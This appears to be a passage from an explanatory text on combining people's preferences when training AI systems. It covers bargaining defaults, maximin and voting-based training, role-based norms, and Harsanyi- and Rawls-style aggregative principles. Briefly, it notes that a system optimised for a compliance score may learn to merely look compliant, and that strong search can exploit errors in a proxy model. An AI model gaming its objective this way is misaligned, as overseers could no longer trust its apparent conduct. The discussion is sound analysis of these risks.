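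Bargaining depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens without an agreement. If Ann and Ben each have one delegate and the default is a lottery, each can expect 0.5 from refusing to compromise. The compromise is worth only 0.4 to Ann, so her delegate will turn it down. If the default were that the plot became a dump, her delegate would have a reason to accept. Whoever sets the default therefore has a lot of power over the result.

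A moral parliament doesn't have to start with a single utility function, but anyone who automates it has to predict what the delegates would agree on. If the system then maximises the probability of agreement, it has a single objective again. Theories that nobody has thought of also have no influence, because they have no delegates.

### Maximin and voting-based training

Similar ideas have led to new ways of training language models. In maximin training, developers train a separate reward model for each group of users, then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst.

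Maximin training would help in the earlier example, where 60% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Pooled training led to A, with an average utility of 0.6. Maximin training would give B about 91% of the time and A the rest, so both groups would get about 0.91. That is slightly below the average of 0.94 from always giving B, but far above the 0.6 from always giving A.

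However, developers using this method need to know which group is doing worst, and people's choices may not show this. In the example, everyone in a group makes the same choice, so the votes show which answer each group prefers but not by how much. Developers have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale by some other means, which brings back the problem of interpersonal comparisons. They also have to choose the groups. A minority within a group can still lose out, and dividing people into smaller groups gives more influence to whoever is hardest to satisfy.

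Voting-based training is meant to avoid scales. Nash learning, for instance, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. When the majorities go in a circle, as in the earlier example of P, Q and R, and are equally large, it gives each answer a third of the time. No single reward function could represent those majorities, so in this respect the method does without one.

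Nash learning doesn't protect minorities, though. With only answers A and B, the 60% majority wins and it always gives A, as does strong optimisation of a pooled reward. In practice, developers also have to train the system on predicted votes, so prediction errors can still distort its answers. Counting votes differently and favouring the worst-off group of raters both depend on who the raters are. Neither will represent future people or animals if no rater speaks for them.

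### Norms for different roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences, much as people expect different things from a doctor and a judge. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. They also propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, so different systems would follow different ones.

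Critics raise several objections to combining preferences. Finding the best option for a whole society's preferences is computationally intractable, and people have an incentive to misreport what they want. What people say they prefer may also differ from what is good for them or what others can accept. Developers sometimes ask raters whether an answer meets a particular standard, then treat the reply as a judgement about which answer is best overall. The helpfulness and harmlessness data discussed earlier mixed two such standards.

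A norm can protect people whose needs are lost in an average. In the college-application assistant example, training on everyone's choices teaches the system to mention the Pell Grant less. A human adviser has a duty to tell students about money they may need, even if most of them don't need it. If the company's customers and the students agreed on that standard, the system wouldn't have to weigh the irritation of many people against the needs of a few.

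Many norms also set only a minimum standard of conduct. Once an adviser has told a student about a grant, telling her ten more times doesn't make him a better adviser. A system that has to meet such a standard faces less pressure towards extremes than one that has to keep raising a score. The standard can leave some choices open, as Eckersley's partial orderings do.

The proposal still needs some way to judge whether a system follows its norms. If developers train the system to maximise a compliance score, that score becomes a new proxy, and the system may learn to look compliant. Norms can also conflict, as when a patient's privacy endangers someone else, and resolving each conflict still requires weighing values. Several systems could each follow their own norms and together produce a result that nobody wants.

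Norms may also limit what people can ask for. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from those that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what a human would do. They think outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how. A norm about how a good medical researcher behaves is safer in some ways, but it gives less guidance about methods no researcher has thought of.

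Negotiation can reach a fair result only if the parties have reasonably equal power, and a company may have far more influence than its users. The result may also harm those who take no part, including animals and future people, who can't. Someone could represent animals and future people, but the negotiating parties would first have to agree that these groups matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

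### Choosing as if everyone's outcomes were one's own

Aggregative principles combine people's lives instead of their utilities. The planner imagines one self-interested person who faces everyone's outcomes, and chooses what that person would choose. The person might have an equal chance of being anyone, as in Harsanyi's argument. She might know only that she will be one of these people, with no idea how likely each one is, as in Rawls's. Or she might live every life in turn, from the earliest-born to the last, an idea the philosopher William MacAskill has used to argue for caring about future generations.

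Aggregative principles give the decision to a model of how humans actually choose, so the planner never has to maximise a number. If no human would torture an innocent person for any gain, a planner who follows such a principle won't either. A planner who maximises a utility function might, because almost any action gets the highest score in some situation. The model also includes many values that nobody has to write down separately.

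The results can differ from those of a sum. Many people offered an equal chance of being Ann or Ben would probably choose the compromise, which guarantees at least 0.4, over the park, which might give them nothing. Someone who must live every life in turn might also refuse one life of torture in return for slight improvements to a billion others, since she would certainly experience the torture.

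The main objection is that these differences disappear if the imagined person is rational in the standard sense. A person who satisfies the expected-utility axioms and has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben maximises the average of the utilities in the table, so she chooses the park or the shops. If living several lives in turn is worth the sum of what each is worth, the planner maximises total utility. If a person who doesn't know the probabilities values her prospects by the worst one, the planner follows the minimum rule. Each aggregative principle then becomes a familiar formula that gives the planner a single utility function.

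A defender of the principles can reply that real people satisfy these conditions only roughly, and that the exceptions are useful because they prevent extreme choices. But the exceptions include mistakes. Someone who likes things to improve might prefer to live a life at 60 and then one at 80, rather than one at 90 and then one at 81. A planner who copied her would make both people worse off just so that the second life was better than the first. People also ignore some small risks and panic about others, so a planner who copied them could make decisions that depend on how someone described the odds.

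Critics add that ethics is about which preferences people should have, so a planner has no reason to copy the errors in their actual preferences. The planner could instead use a model of a wiser and more consistent person. But the more consistent this imagined person is, the more she resembles a utility maximiser, and the less reason there is to trust her to refuse what an ordinary human would refuse.

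A planner also needs to know how people would choose in situations nobody has faced, such as living billions of lives one after another. Any model of these choices will be another proxy, and a strong search for plans the model would accept could exploit its errors. The planner must also decide whose lives to include. If she leaves out the hens, the person imagined living these lives never has to live in a cage and has no selfish reason to care what happens there.
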